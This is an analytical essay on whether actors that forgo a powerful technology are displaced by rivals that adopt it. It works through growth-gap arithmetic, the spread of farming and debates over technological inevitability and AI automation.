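# Competitive selection against actors that exercise technological restraint

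## The argument that restraint loses, and the terms it uses

Competitive selection against technological restraint is the process by which actors that refuse a powerful technology lose ground to rivals that use it. The actors may be firms, states or, in speculation about the far future, settlements in space. Writers in international relations, economics and philosophy have argued that, unless something stops it, this process leaves the world dominated by actors that never exercised restraint.

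In an invented case, two neighbouring states, Upland and Lowland, have the same population and income and a long quarrel over a river. Engineers in both learn to build an engine that does the work of forty labourers. Upland's assembly bans the engine because it fears for village life, and it intends the ban to be permanent. Lowland builds engines by the thousand. Two generations later, several outcomes are possible. Lowland may have invaded Upland. It may instead have stayed at peace and grown so much that Upland, though no poorer than before, is now small by comparison. Upland's assembly may have repealed the ban out of fear. The ban may still stand, but with half of Upland's young people gone to Lowland's cities and the rest dependent on trade with Lowland. Or Upland may be living as it did before, behind its mountains.

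### What counts as restraint

Technological restraint is a lasting decision not to develop or use a technology that is within reach and would bring an advantage. An actor that forgoes the technology is a restrainer, and one that uses it is an adopter. These labels apply to one technology at a time, so a state can be a restrainer in nuclear weapons and an adopter in computing. A restrainer's competitive disadvantage is the growth, power or security it gives up relative to adopters.

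Under this definition, a state with no engineers and no uranium does not show restraint by having no bomb, and neither does an actor that never thought of the technology or misunderstood its own position. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), uses nearly the same definition (a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it) and lists many technologies that people built late or never built. People had been weaving for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle arrived in 1733, but nobody had refused to use it. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because of a widespread but false belief that Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases on the list come much closer to restraint. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of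 them, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons.

The phrase "would bring advantage" is the hard part to apply. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, with 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It was never built, but it might have given its owner no advantage over smaller bombs. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of their cost as well as fears about risk. Maas warns of the opposite mistake, which is to overlook real restraint. People who look back at an abandoned technology tend to assume that it was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it, and unbuilt machines leave so little trace that many cases are forgotten. Restraint will seem too easy to someone who counts every cancelled project as an example of it, and impossible to someone who explains every case away.

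Delay differs from restraint because it is temporary. A government that halts work on a technology until its safety tests come in accepts a limited loss, although in a fast-growing economy even a short wait can mean a large one. Ordinary regulation also differs from restraint, because it sets conditions on the use of a technology without giving the technology up. Civilian nuclear power is near the border between regulation and restraint. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi points out that many countries restrict it more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer, and he thinks they could become more competitive by relaxing the rules (he grants that the example is controversial). A country that licenses reactors slowly is regulating, while one that shuts its last reactor and permanently bars new ones is exercising restraint and loses more competitiveness as a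 result.

The computer scientist Bill Joy proposed a broader restraint, which he called "relinquishment", in a 2000 essay that Maas takes as his starting point. Joy meant limiting the development of any technology too dangerous to have around, and artificial intelligence was among the candidates. The argument that restraint loses concerns what happens when some actors relinquish a technology and others do not.

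### Four ways of losing

Actors that exercise restraint can decline without anyone planning it, through selection. Selection is change in the make-up of a population because some types grow, survive or spread more than others, and it works on societies as well as on animals. Assadi's main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so they could support larger populations, and they tended to win when growing numbers brought the two groups into conflict over territory. Foragers had to migrate, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, so it is doubtful that many people would have chosen the change. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces and that almost no one would have chosen.

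He presents this account of farming as a plausible reading of the evidence. It is an imperfect example of restraint, because it is hard to know whether a given band of foragers refused farming or never had the opportunity. It does show that losing can take more than one form. Restrainers can lose in four ways, which differ in what comes to an end.

| Way of losing | What happens | The actor | Its restraint |
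|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | An adopter seizes the restrainer's territory or assets by force | Ends | Usually ends too |
| Shrinking share | Adopters grow faster, and the restrainer holds a falling fraction of the world's wealth, people or power | Survives | Survives |
| Emulation | The restrainer decides to copy its rivals | Survives | Ends |
| Absorption | The restraining society loses its independence or its members through trade, migration or culture | Dwindles or ends | May last among those who stay |

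Conquerors may rule the existing population or replace it with their own. Schmookler (1984), in *The Parable of the Tribes*, a book on power in social evolution, observes that when native peoples have little besides land, and use it in ways that yield little for invaders, the invaders don't gain much by ruling them and collecting revenue. They prefer to bring in their own people and methods, and the inhabitants become superfluous. A low-output way of life can therefore make conquest both more likely and worse for the conquered.

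A shrinking share is the least obvious loss, because the restrainer may be as rich and as numerous as before. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) separates two senses in which rivals can outcompete a group. The group may run out of resources and die out, or it may live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as an ever smaller part of the whole. He doubts that a group in the second position could keep its faster-growing rivals from seizing its property in the long run. Even if it could, he thinks the outcome would be a disaster, because the rivals would have used up resources that might have gone to something better. That last judgement depends on what the restrainer wanted. A smaller share does Upland little harm if it wanted only to keep its villages, so long as nobody invades, but Upland has lost if it wanted a say in how the whole river valley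 develops.

Bostrom notes that emulation can come early, because powers that foresee defeat may scale back the policies that put them at a disadvantage well before any rival overruns them. Effects that one would expect to take ages may then appear at once. This makes the historical evidence hard to interpret. If we count only the states that practiced restraint and were conquered, we leave out those that saw the danger and changed course in time. But if we treat every late adoption as forced, we overestimate the pressure, since states also copy things because they like them.

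A state can be absorbed without being threatened. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) lists what can happen to a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system while others do well. The others may overtake or invade it, some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may seep in, and the example of richer societies may inspire reform or revolution. He counts all this as a benefit of having many states, since it limits the damage a bad government can do. But the same processes also act on a state that is poorer because it restrained technology for good reasons, since people who want higher wages will leave either way.

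### Where the argument comes from

The oldest strand of the argument is the realist theory of states, which starts from the premise that no authority stands above them. Kenneth Waltz, its best-known modern exponent, held that states which fail to copy their most successful rivals suffer for it. Around the turn of the century, two writers applied the idea to much longer periods. The economist Robin Hanson modelled a race to settle space that uses up the resources the settlers are racing for, and Bostrom argued that powers which pursue anything other than their own productivity become marginal or extinct, or else abandon the pursuit. The political scientist Allan Dafoe applied the idea to technology, arguing that military and economic competition keeps its development on a narrow set of paths. The most recent work concerns what competition would do after artificial general intelligence (AGI),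 meaning AI able to do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people. It includes Assadi's paper and a July 2025 talk in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete in the long run even if engineers learn to make AI pursue whatever goals they give it.

Bostrom and Carlsmith are mainly concerned with whether beings that value leisure, beauty or conscious experience can survive among beings that value only output. Refusing a technology is a narrower matter, because an actor may refuse one technology and use all the others as efficiently as possible. Its handicap is then only as large as that technology's contribution. So the general argument applies to restraint only where the refused technology matters enough to competitive success.

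### The six premises

None of these writers sets the argument out in quite the following form, but its parts can stand separately:

1. Some actors forgo a technology that others keep.
2. The technology gives adopters a lasting advantage.
3. The advantage turns into displacement (by conquest or by a shrinking share), emulation or absorption.
4. Restrainers cannot shelter from the competition.
5. Adopters survive their own technology.
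6. Nobody makes the restraint general.

The conclusion is that, over long periods, restrainers cease to exist, lose their independence, stop exercising restraint or lose influence, and adopters decide what comes next.

Shelter, in the fourth premise, can come from distance or from a defensive advantage, a condition in which holding territory or assets takes far fewer resources than seizing them. Assadi suggests that distance may have sheltered the Andamanese, foragers on islands in the Indian Ocean, because nobody could compete with them for land until farming peoples had ships good enough to reach them. The fifth premise matters because people who refuse a technology usually do so because they think it is dangerous. If they are right, the adopters may be the ones who disappear.

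The sixth premise depends on how power is distributed. A dominant enforcer is one actor strong enough to impose restraint on all the others. Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The two overlap, but a dominant enforcer might enforce one ban and leave everything else alone, while Bostrom's singletons include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine and even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent colonies within its reach. In a multipolar order, by contrast, several independent powers persist and none can dictate to the rest.

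In a multipolar order, all parties could still agree to restrain themselves. Carlsmith distinguishes an arms race, in which every party would prefer that all of them stopped, from competition with a rival that wants growth for its own sake. In an arms race, the obstacles to agreement are trust and verification, but a rival that wants growth for its own sake has no reason to sign. Maas reports a similar worry among sceptics of restraint in AI, that careful developers who hold back would only leave the technology to less scrupulous ones.

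The conclusion needs all six premises to be true, and this weakness is easy to miss because each one sounds plausible. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 percent. They are not really independent, since a technology with an enormous advantage also makes shelter harder to find, so the true figure could be a good deal higher. A false premise would not show that restraint is safe, because restrainers can lose for reasons unrelated to the technology they refused.

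Restrainers exist today, and many costly practices are widespread, but Assadi gives two reasons not to treat this as evidence that they will last. People are now far richer than subsistence requires, so they can afford practices that a poorer population could not, and technology changes too quickly for selection to sort institutions at one level of technology before the next arrives. He thinks both conditions may pass. Bostrom adds that the long run could be quite short in a population of digital minds that copy themselves at will. These are fair points, but a claim about the long run without dates is nearly impossible to refute. Even after Upland had survived for two centuries, a believer could still answer that two centuries is not long. The premises therefore need rates and durations as well as mechanisms. The next sections test them in turn, beginning with how large a gap in growth has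 to be, and how long it has to last, before it displaces anyone.

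## How a difference in growth displaces an actor

How far Upland falls behind a peaceful Lowland depends on how much faster Lowland grows and for how long.

### What selection requires

Selection requires actors to differ in ways that affect how fast they grow or how long they survive. The differences also have to last, and selection needs enough time to act. None of this requires genes. People inherit culture by imitating parents, teachers and neighbours, and *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002) argues that selection between groups acts more readily on cultural differences than on genetic ones. This is because migrants bring their genes with them, which soon makes neighbouring groups genetically alike, but they tend to adopt the majority's customs where they settle, and the locals punish those who don't. A group's customs can therefore survive a steady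 turnover of members.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny is more sceptical. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, he argues that people piece together what they know from many teachers and from their own surroundings, so a cultural trait has no clear parent and no line of descent for selection to act on. This objection is serious for personal habits and craft skills, but it matters less for a national ban, because a statute stays in force until someone repeals it, however citizens formed their opinions. A model of restraint still has to allow for sudden repeal.

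### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose that restrainers and adopters each grow at a steady rate, and let g be the adopters' growth rate minus the restrainers'. The ratio of restrainers to adopters after t years is then

ratio = starting ratio × exp(−g × t)

and the restrainers' share of the total is the ratio divided by one plus the ratio. Only the gap counts. Rates of 2 and 3 percent give the same ratio as rates of 7 and 8 percent.

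If Upland and Lowland start out equal and grow at 2 and 3 percent a year, the ratio of Upland's economy to Lowland's after 100 years is exp(−1), or 0.37, and Upland's share of their combined output is about 27 percent. After 500 years its share is 0.7 percent. Upland's economy still grows about sevenfold in the first century, so its citizens might see no sign of failure unless they compared it with Lowland's.

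Other gaps give very different dates for a restrainer that starts with half of the total:

| Growth gap (percentage points a year) | Years until its share is 10 percent | Years until its share is 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,200 | 4,600 |
| 0.5 | 440 | 920 |
| 1 | 220 | 460 |
| 3 | 73 | 150 |
| 10 | 22 | 46 |

A head start helps less than one might expect. If Upland began ten times as large as Lowland, Lowland would catch up in 230 years by growing one percentage point faster per year, or in 23 years by growing ten points faster.

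Growth gaps of about one percentage point a year have lasted for generations. By Assadi's rough figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. If that took two centuries, Britain's economy outgrew the rest of the world's by an average of 1.4 percentage points a year.

The most important assumption is that the growth gap persists. If Lowland grows one percentage point faster for thirty years and Upland then matches its growth, Upland's share settles at 43 percent. A technology that raises Lowland's output by a fifth once, without changing later growth, reduces Upland's share by less than five percentage points. The gap could also widen, as it would if growth were hyperbolic (speeding up as the economy gets larger). The growth rate used for adopters has to subtract losses from any disasters their technology causes.

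Restrainers also have some control over the gap, since growth depends on saving as well as technology. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that selection favours patience, because investors who care more about the distant future reinvest more and end up with more of the wealth. If Upland saved more than Lowland, it could make up part of the growth it lost by having no engines. Tomasik doubts that a very long horizon adds much against rivals who plan well but only for the shorter term.

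### From a small share to extinction

Upland keeps growing in this model, even as its share approaches zero. It would be eliminated only if some further event occurred.

Scarcity is one such event. Tomasik notes that where space or energy is limited, the organisms best at taking what they need to copy themselves become more common at the expense of the rest. Suppose the valley holds a million people, the most it can feed, half of them Uplanders at the start, and the one-point gap persists. The shares change as before, but because the total is fixed, Upland's population now falls with its share. Upland has about 270,000 people after a century and fewer than 7,000 after five. In a little under 1,400 years, the formula puts its population below one.

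In a peaceful valley, displacement would happen through prices. A Lowland farmer with an engine gets more from an acre than an Uplander does, so he can pay more for it. Uplanders who rent can no longer afford to, and those who own land are increasingly tempted to sell. Upland's assembly could forbid sales to outsiders, and the ban would hold as long as Lowland respected the border.

Conquest depends on how much larger one state must be to defeat the other. If Lowland needed to be three times as large as Upland, a one-point gap in growth would take 110 years to produce that ratio. If it needed to be ten times as large, it would take 230 years. Nobody knows the right ratio in general, and weapons can change it enormously. Assadi points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and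 can bombard Seoul. Two equal states with a one-point gap would take 300 years to become that unequal. An actor whose share has fallen to 5 percent may therefore be about to lose everything, or the small share may matter very little.

### When restrainers convert

Upland's assembly may also lose its nerve. Imagine a valley of many villages, some with engines and some without, and let c be the fraction of engine-free villages that take up engines each year. The share s of engine-free villages, weighted by size, then changes at the rate

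ds/dt = −g × s × (1 − s) − c × s

The term with g represents selection, and the term with c represents emulation. The factor (1 − s) makes selection weak while nearly everyone restrains, because there are few adopters to outgrow the rest. Emulation in this form lacks that factor, so a scarcity of adopters doesn't slow it. Starting from one half, a growth gap of one percentage point alone reduces the engine-free share to 27 percent in a century. Conversion at 2 percent a year alone would reduce it to 7 percent, and the two together would reduce it to 3 percent.

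It may be more realistic to assume that villages convert only when they see engines at work nearby. In that case c is also multiplied by (1 − s), and a conversion rate of 2 percent has the same effect on the share as widening the growth gap by two percentage points.

For a single state, c is the yearly chance that it repeals its ban. At 2 percent a year, the ban has about a 14 percent chance of lasting a century and an even chance of being repealed within 35 years. After 35 years, the growth gap has reduced Upland's share only from 50 to 41 percent, so restraint would end while Upland was still nearly Lowland's equal.

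Adopters can also convert to restraint. If one adopter in 500 gave up engines each year and no engine-free village took them up, the engine-free share would settle at 20 percent with a one-point gap in growth, because the new engine-free villages would replace the share that the old ones lost. The argument as usually stated leaves this out. Restraint can survive as a practice even if every community that practises it is in decline, so long as people keep taking it up.

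In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, Richerson models people who imitate members of other groups as well as their own, and norms that benefit a group spread fast under plausible conditions. In *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, Collins asks whether this should be called group selection, since individuals do the copying. The distinction matters a good deal for restrainers, because under imitation no group has to shrink or die. Imitation also doesn't inherently favour power. People copy whatever looks successful to them, so if Uplanders were visibly happier, some Lowlanders might copy them.

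### Farmers and foragers

The spread of farming is the best-documented case of one way of life replacing another over thousands of years. Richerson and Boyd (2001), in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, argue that the unstable climate of the last ice age made farming impossible. After the climate settled about 11,500 years ago, they write, farming became "compulsory, in the long run at least", because farming populations could generally out-compete foragers.

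That leaves open whether foragers copied farming or lost their land to farmers. *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* sets out the two possibilities for Europe. In demic diffusion, farming populations themselves move and multiply. In cultural diffusion, foragers join farming communities, through intermarriage or by learning to farm. (The second category lumps emulation together with absorption, which is a nuisance here.)

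Ancient DNA can help tell them apart, because foragers who took up farming would have left farming descendants with local ancestry. Farmers from the Aegean and western Anatolia began to expand into Europe around 8,600 years ago, according to *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*. In an early study of a graveyard in Germany, Wolfgang Haak and colleagues found strong evidence that the farmers had come from the east, as Robinson (2010) reported in *Ancient DNA Indicates Farmers, not Just Farming, Spread West*. *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic* cites a later estimate that early farmers in both the north and the south of Spain had more than 95 percent Anatolian ancestry.

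Emulation can therefore explain very little of the spread. If the spread from Anatolia to Spain took forty generations, foragers who joined the farmers along the way can have added, on average, only slightly more than 0.1% to the farming population in each generation.

The pattern was less uniform elsewhere and later on. *The ancient cline of haplogroup K*, which uses maternally inherited DNA from 513 early farmers, concludes that the transition was mainly demic but that cultural diffusion mattered more in some regions, such as Scandinavia and the Paris Basin. Foragers also went on living alongside the farmers, and in some places forager ancestry rose after the first farmers had settled. *The genomic footprints of migration* warns that DNA can miss migrations between genetically similar peoples, or by migrants who left no children. Neither problem seems likely to overturn the Spanish result,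 since European foragers and Anatolian farmers were genetically distinct.

So farming first spread across Europe mainly through growth and migration, with little copying. This is the reverse of what happens to Upland when its assembly has a 2 percent chance of repeal each year. The most likely explanation is that c was tiny. Foragers who noticed the early farmers' poor health, for which Assadi cites work by Lambert (2009) and Larsen (1995), had little reason to imitate them. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history. Farming could still spread, because the equation depends only on the number of people, not on how well they ate.

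The simple model treats everyone as a neighbour of everyone else, so its account of the speed of displacement needs correcting. The archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza estimated that farming spread across Europe at about one kilometre a year. They noted that this matches a model in which farmers multiply and their children settle a little further on. In the standard form of that model, the frontier moves at a constant speed proportional to the square root of the growth rate, so farmers who multiplied four times as fast would have advanced only twice as fast. Foragers near the frontier might lose their land within a lifetime, but farming would take about 2,000 years to reach a band 2,000 kilometres ahead of it.

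### How quickly groups replace groups

Farming gave a large advantage in numbers, but most differences between societies are subtler. The best evidence on how fast displacement happens in these subtler cases comes from the New Guinea highlands, where clans often fought one another and anthropologists recorded the results. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson collected the records in 1995. Peter Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* reports from their figures that the share of clans going extinct per 25-year generation ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 percent across peoples, with a median of 16.7 percent. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* gives a lower figure from the same paper, 10 percent every 25 years.

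These rates put a rough limit on how fast selection between clans can work. Suppose a custom kept a clan from ever dying out, while clans without it died out at the median rate and surviving clans of both kinds replaced the lost ones in proportion to their numbers. Clans with the custom would then grow 0.7 percentage points a year faster, and the custom would take about 600 years to spread from 10 to 90 percent of clans. At the lower extinction rate, it would take a little over 1,000 years. No real custom protects a clan completely, and one that cut the risk of extinction from 16.7 to 12 percent per generation would take about 2,000 years.

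Even these figures may overstate selection. Richerson and colleagues concede that the New Guinea records contain little information about which customs the winning clans had, so the records are better evidence that selection could have happened than that it did. Extinction in these records meant that a defeated clan broke up, but most of its members survived and joined other clans, often where they had relatives. Turchin adds that nearly all of this turnover took place among clans that shared a language, and that whole language groups hardly ever disappeared. New Guinea still has more than a thousand languages, and he says the mountains and forests kept wars small. Wars among clans in the same language group would give no advantage to a custom that all of those clans shared.

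Replacement can go faster when larger units compete. The Nuer, cattle herders in southern Sudan, had marriage-payment customs that held together larger tribes than those of the neighbouring Dinka, and larger tribes could field larger forces. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense and absorbed many Dinka lineages. Richerson and colleagues take the case from the anthropologist Raymond Kelly. It shows that an advantage in organisation can shift territory from one group to another in roughly a century, though a single striking case is weak evidence of the usual speed.

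### Whether technology changes too fast for selection

If selection between societies commonly takes centuries, it seems too slow to matter when the leading technologies change every few decades. In *Cultural Network Structure*, Robin Hanson lists slow enough environmental change as a condition for healthy cultural evolution, along with variety, strong selection and slow internal drift. Assadi illustrates the problem with the saying that generals always fight the last war. If the next war is different, the practices that won the last one don't have time to take over.

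The share equation shows how strong this protection could be. Suppose that technology changes every thirty years, and that each time Upland's way and Lowland's way are equally likely to have the one-point advantage for the next thirty. After 500 years, there would be a roughly two-in-three chance that Upland's share was between about 23 and 77 percent. If Lowland had held the advantage throughout, Upland's share would be 0.7 percent.

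Assadi replies that this protection would end if technological change slowed or stopped, because selection would then have enough time to work. Incomes might also fall back towards subsistence if fixed resources limit total wealth while population keeps growing. Stagnation would hurt restrainers in two ways, because the same actors would keep winning and a falling share would start to mean falling numbers. The limit on wealth may not be far off on the timescale of the long-run argument, since an economy that grew at 2 percent a year would be 22,000 times its original size after 500 years.

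The reply is sound within its limits, but it depends on a stagnation that nobody can date, and it assumes that restraint will not have ended or become universal by then. Tomasik calls the present an "age of spandrels", in which most of what people do is a by-product of inherited tendencies and not something that selection favours. He thinks competition might return when resources run short, but he is wary of theoretical arguments for dramatic change because it is often easy to construct a convincing argument for the opposite conclusion.

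Rapid change protects only some actors that exercise restraint. If a state refuses one kind of engine, that engine may be obsolete in thirty years, and the state will no longer be at a disadvantage for lacking it. But if it refuses a technology on which later ones build, such as electricity, it falls further behind with each new invention, and faster invention widens the gap.

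## Which technologies are costly to forgo

A country loses little by refusing a single kind of engine and a great deal by refusing electricity, and most technologies fall somewhere between the two. Adopters therefore gain a lasting advantage from some technologies but not from others, and anyone who argues that countries lose out by exercising restraint needs a way to tell which technologies give that advantage.

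### Where the pressure to adopt comes from

From the 1960s to the 1980s, several prominent writers described technology as a force that carries people along whether they like it or not. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied individual inventions closely and found that people with competing ideas had shaped them, so that nobody could have known in advance what a bicycle would look like. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on scenarios for AI, cites Alex Roland's similar argument that military technologies do not develop inevitably and that people can resist the historical forces around them.

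Dafoe thinks both camps are right, but about different scales. He compares the constructivists to scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown rocks, and who dismiss a colleague for noticing that the sea rises and falls with the Moon. The colleague has found a real pattern but cannot explain it. In 2015, Dafoe proposed a mechanism for the large patterns of history, which he called "military-economic adaptationism". He restated it in a February 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours.

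A new technology makes new ways of living possible, but as Dafoe puts it, it only opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". At first, each group can use the technology or ignore it. Once one group uses it in a way that brings more wealth or military strength, its neighbours must either adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

Local choice survives because small projects need few resources. Someone can live in an unusual house with a plot and some money, but getting the whole country to live that way takes a great deal of money and means overcoming opponents, so the project has to fund itself. Choice also narrows over time, since a country may enjoy a century of peace before a stronger neighbour appears. Dafoe describes layers of selection, with psychology and culture at the bottom, economic and military competition above them, and the natural environment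 at the top. A society could succeed at one layer and fail at a higher one, for example by winning all its wars but ruining the land it lives on.

Wars are rare, so most of the pressure comes from anticipating them. Governments imagine the next war and reform before it comes, much as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel to find flaws without crashing aeroplanes. Dafoe borrows the term "vicarious selection" for this. He concedes that a historian could equally well attribute the same reforms to an ideology of national greatness, which makes the theory hard to test.

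Dafoe's examples vary in strength. The clearest is Tokugawa Japan, which gave up firearms and limited its contact with the world until American steamships arrived in 1853. He also cites the historian Thomas Hughes on British electricity. Britain long kept small local power stations, which suited its preference for local government, and moved to a national grid when the cost became excessive. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament authorised the grid in 1926, so the First World War fits the timing better. Britain kept an inefficient system for decades without losing its independence.

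The theory applies best to large systems, long periods and strong competition. Dafoe says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though warnings about falling behind an adversary can still influence domestic politics. The strength of competition also depends on how power is distributed. *Technological Change and the International System* (2021) examines two hundred years of technology adoption and finds that states adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated. That would make a multipolar order harder on actors that exercise restraint than a world with one leading power, even if that power enforced no rules. Two centuries include only a few large shifts in the concentration of power, so the result is somewhat uncertain.

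### The case for inevitability, and the replies

A much stronger claim than Dafoe's comes from three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that sells products for automating work. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Their essay ends with an invitation to software engineers to apply for jobs at the company. It has four premises:

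1. Inventions arrive soon after they become possible, often from several people at once.
2. Isolated societies converge on the same technologies.
3. Bans fail when a technology brings a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute.
4. AI that fully replaces human workers is a technology of this kind.

The evidence for simultaneous invention is good. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for the telephone on 14 February 1876. Dafoe makes a related point about AI, that neural network methods depended on cheap computing, and once computing was cheap enough any doctoral student might have discovered them. The cases of Hall and Bell show that one inventor who refuses will achieve little, but they don't show that a state can't refuse,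 because nobody had forbidden either man to work.

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, accepts that each invention suggests the next to many people at once. He denies that this fixes the order, since people could build bigger shields before anyone built bigger arrows. (Drago co-founded another AI company, Workshop Labs, and wants talented engineers to build tools that assist workers, so he has an interest too.)

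Drago is more effective on convergence, because the order in which inventions become possible doesn't determine which of them people will use. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common after more than 10,000 years apart, including irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies, and they count the wheel among the things that different civilisations invented independently. Drago replies that the Aztecs knew the wheel but put it on toys, not carts. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. He answers that people could have pushed the carts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the animals' backs. Maas collects other surprising premodern cases in *No True Scotland* and concludes that societies had more viable paths open to them than we would naively assume. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg,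 but it changed much less in China than in Europe, partly because a printer needed thousands of characters.

These cases weaken the argument about restraint less than they weaken the essay. The Aztecs had no neighbours with carts. Drago also points out that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed the state, which he attributes to a lack of the kind of competition that produces states. Dafoe would give the same explanation. As with the Andamanese, selection depends on what happens after an isolated society meets one that has adopted the technology.

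The premise about bans matters most here but has the weakest evidence. Apart from nuclear weapons, which several states built despite efforts to stop them, Barnett and colleagues give three examples. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but failed to contain Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the effort collapsed within five years. None of these governments gave up the technology itself. Britain kept using its machines, and the American government kept encrypting its messages. The governments were trying to keep a technology from other people, which is different from restraint and may well be harder.

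*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* suggests that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. A new technology needs capital, educated people and the prospect of profit, among other things, and few countries have them all. Once the technology exists, others can copy a design that they know to be useful. If this is right, a ban by the few most inventive countries could delay a technology everywhere, and during the delay those countries would have no competitors using it.

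Drago's main objection is that Barnett and colleagues begin with a claim about technologies in general and end with one about only those that bring an overwhelming advantage. No case could count against the narrower claim, because whenever people forgo a technology, a defender can say that its advantage wasn't overwhelming. His counterexample is renewable energy. Governments subsidised wind and solar power while they were still uneconomic, and the subsidies helped to create a substitute for fossil fuels. Dafoe is more doubtful about this kind of steering, because it requires someone to identify two workable paths ahead of the market and predict where each one leads, and people are bad at both.

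Barnett and colleagues disagree with Drago about whether AI that assists workers can substitute for full automation. Barnett and colleagues compare a cleaner who has a better vacuum with a robot that cleans alone. The cleaner has to be in the room, while a factory can build a thousand robots for a thousand rooms. Drago expects a large market for AI that keeps workers competitive, because people will pay to stay employed. He admits that this market depends on workers having money to spend and could shrink once machines have replaced enough of them. The cleaning example seems to me the better guide to routine work in the long run, but it assumes a robot that does the whole job. The advantage of automation is much smaller while a person still has to finish the last tenth.

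### A test that does not depend on hindsight

People can fix the problem Drago complains about by judging a technology on features they can estimate before they know who adopted it. The dispute suggests four such features.

How far an actor falls behind by forgoing a technology depends on how much more its rivals gain by adopting it. A technology that makes everyone richer by the same amount, whether or not they adopt it, creates no gap in growth.

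**Its speed.** Some technologies pay within a few years and others only after generations.

**Substitutes.** Let a be the growth advantage the technology would give if there were nothing else like it, and let r be the fraction of that advantage which the best permitted alternative recovers. The gap that a restrainer faces is then

g = a × (1 − r)

If engines add one percentage point a year to growth and waterwheels provide 80 percent of that benefit, Upland grows 0.2 points a year more slowly than it would with engines. Its share of the valley's output then takes about 1,100 years to fall from a half to a tenth, compared with 220 years without waterwheels.

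The cost of forgoing some technologies depends on whether rivals have them. A state that refuses cannon loses little while its rivals have none, but may lose everything once a rival has some. Refusing central heating, by contrast, leaves its people equally cold whatever its rivals do. A state that forgoes a technology like cannon is safe only while its rivals do the same, so it has to keep watching them.

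A delay before a technology's advantage begins adds a fixed amount to the time that displacement takes, whereas a smaller advantage or a good substitute multiplies that time. A fifty-year delay adds only fifty years, while a good substitute can make displacement take five times as long. Delay therefore explains why a ban has lasted so far, but it gives little protection over many centuries. It does give people time to invent a substitute or reach an agreement.

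Four cases of partial or complete abstention score as follows, with full automation as Barnett and colleagues describe it for comparison:

| Technology | Relative advantage | Speed | Substitutes | Costlier if rivals use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear power | Small to moderate | Slow | Good | Hardly |
| Human cloning | Unknown | Very slow | Education, immigration | Only after decades |
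| Supersonic airliners | Negative for most airlines | A few years | Very good | No |
| Biological weapons, for a nuclear power | Small | Uncertain | Very good | Somewhat |
| Full automation | Very large | Quick | None, in their view | Yes |

### Four technologies that states gave up or held back

Germany closed its last three nuclear power stations in April 2023. Barnett and colleagues attribute such decisions to the ease of replacing nuclear energy with coal, oil, gas or hydroelectric power, and a rough calculation supports this explanation. If a country spends 3 percent of its income on electricity and doing without reactors raises the bill by a fifth, it loses 0.6 percent of its income, and the loss doesn't compound. If it were competing with one equally rich country, its share of their combined income would fall by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The cost may be higher for heavy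 industry, and coal smoke kills people, but neither effect is nearly large enough to displace a country. A neighbour's reactors can also reduce the cost of restraint. Italy closed its own after a referendum in 1987 and has since imported electricity from France, which gets most of its power from nuclear energy.

Human cloning looks like a better counterexample, and Barnett and colleagues call it apparently genuine. Scottish researchers announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Many countries have since outlawed reproductive cloning, and nobody has produced a verified human clone. In 2018 Chinese researchers reported two cloned monkeys, the survivors of dozens of embryos, which suggests that human cloning has not happened partly because people find the risk unacceptable. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage,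 and that only about one human generation has passed. If a state cloned its best physicist, the clone would take about twenty-five years to grow up and graduate, and might not choose physics.

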